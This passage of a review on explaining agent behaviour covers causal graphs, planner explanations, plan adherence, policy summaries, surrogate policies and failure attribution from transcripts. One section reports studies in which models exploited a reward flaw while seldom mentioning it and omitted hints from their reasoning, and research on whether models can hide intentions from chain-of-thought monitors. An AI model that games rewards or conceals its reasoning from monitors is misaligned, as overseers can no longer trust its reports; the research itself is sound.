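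*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a later method that learns the arrows from data. In another StarCraft task, the learned graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers bring in money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so its experience contained too little evidence of the effect. A learned graph therefore describes the environment as the agent experienced it, which can help with diagnosis. If a refund agent's graph had no arrow from the document's version to the correct refund, someone who knew the arrow should be there could identify a gap in the agent's training.

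### What learned values leave out

Yau and colleagues argue that an analyst can't, in general, work out what an agent expects from its value function. In their example, an agent starts at a junction where one turn leads to state $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. In each of these states, one move ends the run with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. Both turns have a value of 2 because the agent can earn 2 either way. Someone who knows only that value can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$.

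The difficulty comes from how a value is put together. Let $H_{s,a}(s',a')$ be the number of times the agent expects to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ after starting with action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\, r(s',a').$$

Many different sets of visits give the same total, just as many different shopping baskets cost €20. Knowing the total and the price of every item in the shop doesn't reveal what is in the basket.

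Yau and colleagues state the result for any task with more than one optimal policy, but it depends on the analyst having only the values, not on the number of optimal policies. Even if only one policy is optimal, a value of 0.70 for the refund agent could mean a 70 per cent chance of earning 1 or a guaranteed partial reward of 0.7. An analyst with the full table of values and a map of the junction could see that the agent will take the reward of 2 after either turn, and would be unsure only about how it breaks the tie. The result therefore doesn't rule out simulation.

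Yau and colleagues object to simulation because it shows what the agent would do now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience, and it became too cautious about taking another card. Its values reflected an exaggerated chance of going over 21. A simulation of the real game would show the correct chance, so it would not explain the agent's caution.

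Their solution is to record the expected visits during training. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, updates a value after each step by

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma\, q(s',a^*) - q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the update, $s'$ is now the next state and $a^*$ is the best action there. Yau and colleagues update the visits at the same time and in the same way:

$$H_{s,a} \leftarrow H_{s,a} + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H_{s',a^*} - H_{s,a}\bigr].$$

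The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then multiplying the second update by the rewards gives the first. The visits and the values therefore agree after every update, even while the values are still wrong. Many sets of visits fit the same values, so agreement alone wouldn't make the record correct. The record is informative because it comes from the same experience as the values, with the same weights.

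For a simulated taxi, the records for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value, the same ambiguity as at the junction. But a full record needs an entry for every pairing of one state-action combination with another. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 combinations and 9 million entries. Neural networks can approximate larger records, but the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts instead of states, such as a pinned piece in chess. The refund agent's developers could record how often it expected a complaint or a second refund, but they would have to choose these concepts before training.

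Yau and colleagues call the recorded events intended outcomes, although the record includes everything the agent expects, whether or not it contributes to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter definition. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. A robot surgeon that operates to save a patient, knowing that the patient may die, doesn't intend the death, because guaranteeing the death wouldn't make withholding surgery as good as operating. By the same test, a refund agent that checks the courier's records while a customer waits expects the wait but doesn't intend it.

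### Explanations from a planner

Automated planning systems start with an explicit model of the task, which reinforcement learning agents often lack. The model lists each action's effects and its preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, so the plan contains the reasons for each step.

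In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) explain steps in a plan using causal links, which connect a step to a later step that depends on one of its effects. A step is necessary if it achieves part of the goal or enables another necessary step. In their example, a phone user wants to email a photo. Opening the album lets the user select the photo, selecting it lets them press "send by email", and pressing that button is part of the task they asked for. The explanation is a logical proof, so it is guaranteed to be correct relative to the planner's model.

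In the refund case, opening the policy document gives the agent the refund rate it needs to calculate the payment. This explains why the agent opened a policy document, but if the model contains only the fact "rate known", the same explanation would apply equally to the outdated document and the current one.

Causal links can also misrepresent a step's purpose. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz describe a robot that serves the only can of coke in a fridge and then refills the fridge, because its instructions require coke to be there. The robot can refill the fridge only when it is empty, so a causal link connects serving the coke to refilling. Reading that link as a purpose would imply that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge. Lindner and Olz therefore test whether an effect made a later step necessary: if the effect had not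 occurred, could the plan have skipped that step? If the fridge had still contained coke, the robot wouldn't have had to refill it, so serving the coke created the need for refilling.

Users who question an action often have an alternative in mind. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) observes that "why did you do that?" frequently means "I would have done something else". Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, asked 15 people to question plans shown in three videos, and 151 of their 168 questions compared the plan with an alternative. Their method adds the user's alternative to the task as a constraint, runs the planner again and shows both plans. If a clerk asks why the agent didn't look for a newer policy before paying, the planner would produce a plan that includes the search. The clerk can then compare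 the two plans and add more constraints. The clerk and the planner must describe the task in the same terms, and the accuracy of the comparison depends on the planner's model.

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user and the planner have different models of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, explain such a plan by correcting the user's model. Let $M^H$ be the user's model and $\pi^*$ a plan that is optimal in the planner's model. The explanation is the smallest set of changes that turns $M^H$ into a model $\hat M$ in which the plan is also optimal:

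$$\min\,\lvert \hat M \,\triangle\, M^H \rvert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \hat M) = C^*_{\hat M}.$$

$\triangle$ marks the differences between two models, $C$ is the cost of the plan, and $C^*$ is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal.

In their example, a robot must carry a block to another location. The user expects it to pick up the block, move, and put it down, but the robot also tucks in its arm before moving. The user doesn't know that the robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch to avoid falling over, or that tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. It is enough to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm, because the robot's plan is then optimal in the user's model too.

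The shortest explanation can fail when the user learns more. If someone later mentions that the robot must also crouch, the plan will look wrong again, because the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also meets this requirement. Chakraborti and colleagues also define longer explanations that remain valid as the user learns the remaining differences. Both kinds assume that the system knows the user's model and that the user can plan as well as the system can.

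Model reconciliation also normally treats the planner's model as correct. If a clerk who knows the current policy asked why the agent refunded only €10, the method would give the late-delivery rate of 10 per cent as the reason. That does explain the refund, but here the agent's model needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the user to respond by updating the planner's model. Baier and colleagues consider model reconciliation relevant to reinforcement learning too, but report that researchers have done very little to adapt it.

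### When the agent writes its own plan

A language-model agent usually has no divided reward, no accessible value function and no formal model of its task. It can, however, write a plan before it acts. Such a plan looks like a ready-made explanation of what each step is for, but only if the agent carries it out. (Later sections examine the reasoning that agents write as they work, and attempts to find plans in a model's activations.)

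Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans for tasks in four benchmarks. The agent then worked one step at a time, with the plan in its input but nothing to enforce it. A rule-based program checked whether all the plan's checkable steps appeared in the right order, while allowing extra actions in between. The percentages of runs that passed were:

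| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (tasks in a simulated home) | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 45 | 36 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 68 | 42 | 61 |

Longer plans passed much less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's runs passed 39 per cent of the time with plans of 4 or 5 steps and 10 per cent with plans of 8 to 10. Much of this drop is expected from such a strict test. If every step had the same chance of being carried out in order, doubling a plan's length would reduce a pass rate of 39 per cent to about 15 per cent. But on ALFWorld, the pass rate fell from between 37 and 50 per cent to about 1 per cent or less, far more than this calculation predicts.

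Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so these pass rates are rough. A departure from the plan may also be sensible, for example when an object isn't where the agent expected it.

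Software can force an agent to keep to its plan. Oota and colleagues built four such systems, one of which revises the remaining steps after every action. On ALFWorld, agents using that system completed every step they had planned, but solved only 55 to 66 per cent of the tasks. A plan that changes after each action will match what the agent does, but its first version may be little help in predicting how the run will end. Plans that a language-model judge rated higher were also hardly more likely to succeed, with correlations of at most 0.18 between rating and success.

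Other agents receive their plan from a developer. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which software-repair agents worked under eight variations of their instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the four phases in order but added others. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced plan violations and helped the agents fix more bugs. On a harder benchmark, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average.

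Liu and colleagues scored each run on whether it included all the phases, kept them in order and avoided any others, and then combined the three scores. People's and software's labels for which phase an action belonged to agreed almost perfectly (0.99), perhaps because the phases are so broad. But broad phases also make the scoring more lenient. A run that reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code gets 0.75 for order but still 0.91 overall if it does everything else correctly.

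A match between a plan and a run doesn't show that the plan guided the agent. Without any plan, the agents followed routines from their training that partly overlapped with the standard plan, so some of their steps would have matched it anyway. A plan can also influence an agent that doesn't follow it. Removing a phase from the instructions made the agents fix fewer bugs, even when they usually skipped that phase. To find out what a plan contributes, researchers have to change it and see what the agent does differently.

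A plan may leave out the decision that matters even if the agent follows it exactly. The refund agent could write that it will read the late-delivery policy, look up the order, check the delivery date and pay the refund. Its 40 steps would match this plan, but the plan would not explain why the agent opened the outdated document instead of the current one.

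## Can a whole policy be summarised or replaced by a simpler one?

A written plan covers a single run. Before a retailer lets an agent handle thousands of claims, it will want to know what the agent does in general, including on kinds of claim nobody has tried yet.

Explanations of individual decisions don't give the retailer a description of the agent's whole policy. If claims differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the customer is a member and whether an outdated policy document is still on file, there are 1,024 kinds of claim, and 50 explained decisions cover at most 5 per cent of them. Each explanation holds for its own case and perhaps for similar ones, but readers have to guess how similar a case must be. If the current policy document topped the search results in all 50 cases, readers couldn't tell whether the agent chooses documents by position or by date. *Summarizing Agent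 Strategies* argues for summaries because they present behaviour in a range of situations, so users don't have to ask about each one.

### Choosing which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, built summaries from short clips of an agent at work. Their method favours states where the choice of action matters most, which it measures by the gap between the best and worst action values:

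$$I(s) = \max_a q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a q^\pi(s,a).$$

If the refund agent earns 1 for the right refund and nothing otherwise, three situations might score as follows:

| Situation | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5: the search lists an old and a current policy | Open the current one (0.90) | Open the old one (0.10) | 0.80 |
| Step 12: the customer asks how long the claim will take | Answer at once (0.90) | Look up the order first (0.89) | 0.01 |
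| Step 40: the agent knows the correct rate and the price | Pay €20 (1.00) | Pay €10 (0.00) | 1.00 |

The method runs the agent, scores each state as it comes up, and keeps a fixed number of clips. If a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, it replaces that state. The method also includes a few neighbouring states so that viewers can follow the action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines the summary as $k$ clips of $l$ consecutive states with their actions. With five clips of ten steps, viewers see 50 of the 40,000 steps in a thousand refund runs, so the choice of clips matters a great deal.

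A summary with two clips would probably show two payments from different runs, since both score 1.00. Amir and Amir also tried a variant that aims for diversity. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. A second payment then competes only with the first, which leaves room for the policy search. (A later section discusses whether such clips help people.)

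The score works badly when every state matters a little. Suppose the agent picks a slightly worse reply in each of 100 exchanges and loses 0.02 each time. The total loss is 2, twice the value of a correct refund, but no single exchange scores high enough to appear in the summary. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act alike in the most important states can also have similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses criteria besides differences in value, and can show sequences of relevant states instead of single moments.

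HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own values, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of a decomposed reward, the agent valued carrying on with the old policy at 6.0 and searching for a newer one at 5.7, so the importance score for that choice would be 0.3. With the correct accuracy figures, the values would be −2.0 and 5.6, for a score of 7.6. The summary would omit the choice that ruins the refund because the agent's incorrect values make it look unimportant.

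Another approach is to choose states from which a reader could work out the rest of the policy. The best choice then depends on how the reader generalises. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* compared two kinds of simulated reader. One copied what the agent had done in similar states, while the other inferred the agent's rewards and planned accordingly. All the readers did best with summaries selected for their own way of reasoning. In a grid world, no selection method worked well for readers who reasoned differently from the kind it was designed for, though some methods did better than others in Pac-Man and an HIV task.

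### Merging situations into a map

Clips show what the agent did in particular situations, so viewers have to generalise for themselves. An abstract policy graph makes the generalisation explicit by merging similar states into groups and recording how often the agent moves from one group to another. Milani and colleagues credit this method to Topin and Veloso. A graph for the refund agent might have groups such as "no policy yet", "policy opened", "order found" and "refund paid", with a probability on each arrow between them.

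How useful the graph is depends on which states it merges. With the probabilities from the first section, runs that pass through "policy opened" end with the right refund 70 per cent of the time. That figure is correct on average but doesn't describe any actual run, because the chance is 90 per cent with the current document and 10 per cent with the old one. Splitting the group by document would fix this but make the graph larger.

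Some agents use a recurrent network, whose memory is a long list of numbers that changes at every step. Koul and colleagues convert such policies into finite-state machines. They compress the memory into a small set of codes and treat each code as a state. They then record which observations move the machine from one state to another, and merge states that behave identically. The resulting machine can show what the agent remembers. For example, if it has only one state, the agent reacts only to what it currently observes.

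Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues built finite-state machines for tool-using language-model agents from their transcripts alone in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). They first reduce each message to a symbol for the kind of activity, such as the name of the tool. They then merge all points in the runs that follow the same activity into one state. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and runs the code, both searches lead to the same state, and the machine contains a loop between searching and editing. Finally, they drop most transitions that occurred only once.

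A machine built this way has one state per activity plus a starting state. On 12 datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states and could follow at least 99.7 per cent of the average new run. They also rejected at least 99.9 per cent of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. But each state records only the latest activity, so the "search" state doesn't show whether the agent has already edited the file.

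Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four language models on a successor to τ-bench, and it could follow every model's runs completely. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape these machines more than the language model does. This is useful for monitoring, but a machine that fits four different agents equally well can't explain much about how any one of them makes decisions. It also helps little with failures, because a run's fit to the machine predicts success no better than chance. Features such as how often a run visits each state and how unusual its transitions are did much better. On the best dataset, they ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94 per cent of the time.

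### Replacing the agent with a tree or a program

A surrogate policy goes further than a map, because it chooses actions itself. Of the 34 works on surrogates that Saulières lists, 17 use decision trees, 9 use graphs and 5 use programs. A program for the refund agent might have three instructions:

1. Search for "late delivery" and open the first result.
2. Multiply the rate in that document by the price of the order.
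3. Pay the result.

A reader can see from this program that the agent never checks the document's date, without going through 50 examples. According to Milani and colleagues, Verma and colleagues find such programs by searching through variations of a program for one whose outputs are close to the network's on a selection of states.

The program is useful only if the agent behaves as it describes. The usual check is to count how often the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. This is enough for a classifier. A surrogate that agrees with the fraud classifier on 99 per cent of requests will differ on about 10 in 1,000, and none of these differences affects the next request. The same figure can be misleading for an agent, because one different action can change the situations that follow.

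### How small disagreements grow over a run

If a surrogate agrees with the agent on 99 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, its chance of matching the agent through a whole run of $T$ steps is $0.99^T$. This is 67 per cent for 40 steps, 37 per cent for 100 steps, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Matching 90 per cent of 1,000-step runs would require agreement on 99.99 per cent of steps.

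A surrogate's errors are rarely independent, so its error rate per step doesn't show how often it matches the policy over a whole run. With 100-step runs, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean one mistake in every run, so that no run matches completely, or it could mean that every step is wrong in one run out of 100 and the other 99 match perfectly. Analysts should therefore measure agreement over whole runs as well as per step.

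A mistake also changes what the surrogate sees next. It learned from states that the agent visits, and one wrong action may take it somewhere the agent never goes. Its error rate there could be far higher than 1 per cent. Suppose the surrogate makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the agent's path, and after its first mistake gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ steps, so for small $\varepsilon$ the expected number of wrong steps is roughly

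$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2.$$

The exact figures for a surrogate that agrees with the agent 99.9 per cent of the time are:

| Steps in the run | Expected wrong steps if it recovers at once | Expected wrong steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the errors in the middle column but nearly quadruples them in the last one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. If each step costs between 0 and 1, $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, and $\varepsilon$ is the surrogate's error rate on states that the agent visits, then

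$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate and $\pi$ the agent. The bound is a worst case, but some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

A surrogate's errors compound only when its own actions determine what happens next. If an analyst uses a tree to label the steps of a run the agent has already completed, every input comes from the agent's run, so a mistake at one step doesn't change later inputs. The same is true of a classifier's surrogate. Errors can compound when someone uses the tree to predict how a new run will end or runs it in place of the agent.

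Later theory is more encouraging, though mostly for imitators as complex as the agent. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that learn by maximising the log-probability of the agent's recorded actions. They proved that the loss of reward need not grow with the length of the run if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the imitator's class of policies is limited in complexity and contains the agent's policy. A readable surrogate will usually fail the last condition because it is meant to be simpler than the agent.

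Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analysed imitators that can't represent the original exactly. They proved that an imitator trained with any objective based on predicting one step at a time can be worse than the best imitator in its class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to run length. In principle, other methods can avoid this growth, but they may need far more computation. A small decision tree trained step by step to copy a complex agent therefore has no general guarantee that its errors won't compound.

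### Letting the surrogate make its own mistakes

Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, trains the surrogate on the states that its own mistakes lead to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train a surrogate on the agent's runs. They then let the surrogate act and, for every state it reaches, record the action the agent would have taken there. They add these records to the earlier data and train a new surrogate on all of it, repeating the process until the data covers the states the surrogate reaches.

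One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Ordinary imitation of a human driver didn't improve with more data, because the driver's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and its runs contained no example of how to get free.

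DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with roughly $uT\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the surrogates visit during training, and $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total loss if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to $T^2\varepsilon$. For example, a refund surrogate can recover from opening the wrong document by opening the right one, but it may not be able to reverse a payment.

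Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their method, VIPER, draws on the agent's action values as well as its actions. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = v^\pi(s) - \min_a q^\pi(s,a),$$

which is how much the worst action would cost there, and samples training examples in proportion to this weight. For an agent that always takes the action it values most, the weight is the same as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. A small tree can't copy everything, and this encourages it to be accurate where mistakes are expensive.

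Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why agreement with the agent is a poor target on its own. One simple policy agrees with the agent in every state it visits except one but receives no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and scores less than one point below the maximum.

In Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, they compared the smallest trees that reached a given score. The trees' inputs were seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, not the pixels that the original agent saw:

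| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are far smaller, but size is still a problem. An analyst can trace the rules behind any single decision, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree on their own to predict what it will do. In Pong, the last point of score required six times as many nodes, so a reader may be better off with a smaller tree that plays slightly worse. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER doesn't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 per cent less than the network.

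Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automated proof tool found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. The researchers added a rule to the tree and then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

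The original neural network didn't have this flaw in the position the tool found. The tree would therefore have misled someone trying to understand the network, though this hardly matters to someone who plans to use the tree instead, because the proof applies to the tree itself. Milani and colleagues note that, in general, a surrogate explains an approximation, not the original policy. An alternative, used in 54 works that Saulières lists, is to train a readable policy from the start. This leaves no gap between the explanation and the agent, although the restriction may reduce performance.

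### Imitators and written summaries of language-model agents

Recent experiments show that imitators of language-model agents also drift. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues studied two models that had learned to fix software by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, 2025). They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the imitators' histories with Claude's. The distance dipped slightly over the first 10 turns, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while different samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together.

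To reduce the drift, Lauffer and colleagues let the imitator begin a run, handed it over to Claude at a random turn, and kept the runs that ended in a working fix. They then trained the larger imitator on Claude's part of 961 such runs, plus 961 ordinary runs. It solved 23 more of 500 test problems than when it was trained on 2,000 ordinary runs.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a version closer to the original algorithm, with the teacher and the student taking turns at random. The smaller of the two students solved 27.3 per cent of problems, compared with 22.9 per cent after ordinary imitation. The paper also measured how far the student's word choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With ordinary imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13 as training continued, whereas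 with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

These results support the theory, but the students are neural networks with billions of parameters and are no easier to read than the agents they imitate. A student may also solve about as many problems as the original agent but in a different way.

A summary in ordinary language would be easier to read. *From Actions to Words* works towards written summaries of a policy and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study. A language model given many refund transcripts could write that the agent opens the first policy it finds, which is as informative as the three-line program. But the way the model produces this sentence doesn't guarantee that it is true, and a summary of an agent's successes could leave out the habit that causes its failures.

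One way to test a summary is to check whether it helps a reader predict what the agent will do next. Cho and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 mini as the reader, on runs from a customer-service benchmark for online retail. Given only the run so far, the model predicted the next activity correctly 28 per cent of the time. Adding typical workflows from successful runs raised this to 53 per cent, and adding the most likely next steps according to the finite-state machine raised it to 65 per cent. Including the whole machine reduced accuracy to 52 per cent, so the more complete summary was less useful. The researchers had chosen the best format on this dataset, but it also beat the workflows on seven others, with accuracies from 46 to 100 per cent.

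### When no two runs share a state

All these methods generalise by treating some situations as the same. In a game like Pong, a few numbers describe the situation, and similar situations come up often. But a language-model agent's state is its full history, which hardly ever repeats.

HIGHLIGHTS has another problem, even if the analyst can estimate action values. An agent that can write anything always has a disastrous option, such as refunding €10,000. The lowest action value is therefore about the same in every state, and the importance score mostly reflects how well the run is going rather than how much the next choice matters.

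A surrogate's rules can only use the features it is given, so a tree without a feature for the document's date can't contain a rule about it. DAgger also requires the surrogate to complete runs on its own, which a tree can't do because it can't write a search query or reply to a customer. An analyst could let the tree choose the type of action and have the language model fill in the words, but then the surrogate wouldn't explain the words, including the search terms that brought up the old policy.

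Finite-state machines show this dilemma clearly. If every history is its own state, the machine reproduces the recorded runs perfectly but covers no others. If the machine keeps only the type of activity, opening the outdated policy document and opening the current one become the same step, and the refund agent's failed runs look like its successful ones. An analyst could use separate symbols for the two documents, but only after realising that the version matters. Checking the fit to new runs won't reveal the omission, because Cho and colleagues found that the fit stayed above 99.9 per cent at every level of detail they tried.

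## Can a tool-using agent's transcript explain why it failed?

Cho and colleagues built their finite-state machines from sequences of tool names, but a language-model agent's transcript contains much more. The refund agent's transcript records its searches, the documents they returned, what it told the customer and, usually, the reasoning it wrote before each action. An Atari agent's record contains only screens and joystick moves. An employee of the retailer who knows the current refund rate could see the outdated policy at step 5 of the transcript and have a good idea of what went wrong within minutes.

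That reader knows that a newer policy exists, but the transcript doesn't mention it. All 40 steps look sensible to anyone who doesn't know about the newer policy. The retailer may also have thousands of runs, some with hundreds of steps, so it will probably want another language model to read them.

### The agent's own reasoning

The agent's reasoning may not fully explain an action, even though the agent writes it just before acting. At step 5, the refund agent might write that it needs the late-delivery policy and then open the top search result. It may have chosen that result because it was listed first, but the reasoning wouldn't necessarily mention this.

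Researchers can test for such omissions by introducing a known influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In another experiment, models learned to earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the task. They used the exploit on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

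Newer models have replaced both of these, and the rates may have changed. A model can also use a hint by copying the answer, without working anything out. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have given anyway from reasoning the model needs to find the answer. When they made the hidden behaviour hard enough to require several steps of reasoning, the models wrote those steps down, and a monitor could see them. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

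The refund agent's run probably contains both kinds of reasoning. The agent has to combine a rate with a price to work out the payment, so its reasoning is likely to show that 10 per cent of €100 is €10. Opening the first search result takes no working, so the reasoning could show the arithmetic accurately but omit the choice that ruined the refund.

Even incomplete reasoning can help someone else find a mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three language models 311 failed runs of an agent that plays a text-based household game. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed before it has found one. The models identified the faulty step in 56 to 59 per cent of runs when they could read the agent's reasoning, and in only 11 to 15 per cent when they couldn't. This difference probably overstates how much reasoning helps with ordinary failures, because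 the benchmark's designers created the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. An agent that makes a mistake on its own may not write it out so plainly.

### Giving failures a name

Researchers who have many failed runs to explain often sort them into types. The best-known scheme is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers teams of agents that divide up a task. It has 14 types of failure and, according to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), is based on more than 1,600 runs. The survey highlights MAST's finding that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as mistakes by individual models. For single agents, the survey describes a study in which Bouzenia and colleagues examined 120 runs and found incoherent reasoning, failures to use tool results and loops of repeated actions.

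HORIZON, a 2026 study of long tasks, used a language model to sort failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories. One category, "History Error Accumulation", seems to fit the refund agent. Other tools let users define their own categories. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise runs, group them and search them for behaviour that the user describes in words. The retailer could search for runs that relied on a policy without checking its date, but only if someone had already thought to look for that problem.

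People can agree closely on such labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) reports agreement of 0.929 (0 would be chance) between people labelling failures on a software-engineering benchmark. The best language-model judge, which could run code and tests as well as read the transcript, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to mislabel the agent's errors as defects in the task.

Judges do worse if they can't check the result. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), a language model judged whether each of 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench had failed. It called 99 per cent of them failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance. Success depends only on the final database, so a failed run can end with the same polite exchange as a successful one. A judge reading the refund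 run would have the same difficulty without the current policy.

### A cause, or something that comes with failure?

Even a perfectly accurate label doesn't show that the behaviour caused the failure. Suppose the retailer labels 200 runs for whether the agent repeated a search. Half are hard claims and half are easy ones:

| | Agent repeated a search | Agent didn't repeat a search |
|---|---|---|
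| Hard claims | 40 of 80 failed | 10 of 20 failed |
| Easy claims | 2 of 20 failed | 8 of 80 failed |
| All claims | 42 of 100 failed | 18 of 100 failed |

Overall, runs with a repeated search fail more than twice as often as runs without one. But within each row, the failure rate is the same whether or not the agent repeats a search: 50 per cent for hard claims and 10 per cent for easy ones. Hard claims lead to both repeated searches and failures, so stopping the agent from repeating searches would not reduce the failure rate. The association that Chaduvula and colleagues found between inconsistent state tracking and failure could arise in the same way.

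The retailer could discover the problem here by separating hard claims from easy ones. In practice, it may not know what makes a claim hard, and the transcript may not record that. Long runs are also a problem because each step gives a judge another chance to find something to label.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labelling a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They note that MAST's researchers frequently saw verification failures in successful runs. Those researchers also tested redesigns of the systems, with gains of 9.4 and 15.6 per cent, but these gains show the effect of a redesign, not what caused any particular run to fail.

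Pakhomov and Nijkamp also give an example from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services delivered the malicious content in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had used them in 84.6 per cent of the tasks that could be classified, so the high share alone isn't evidence that these responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and the targeted behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show whether service responses are more dangerous than other routes.

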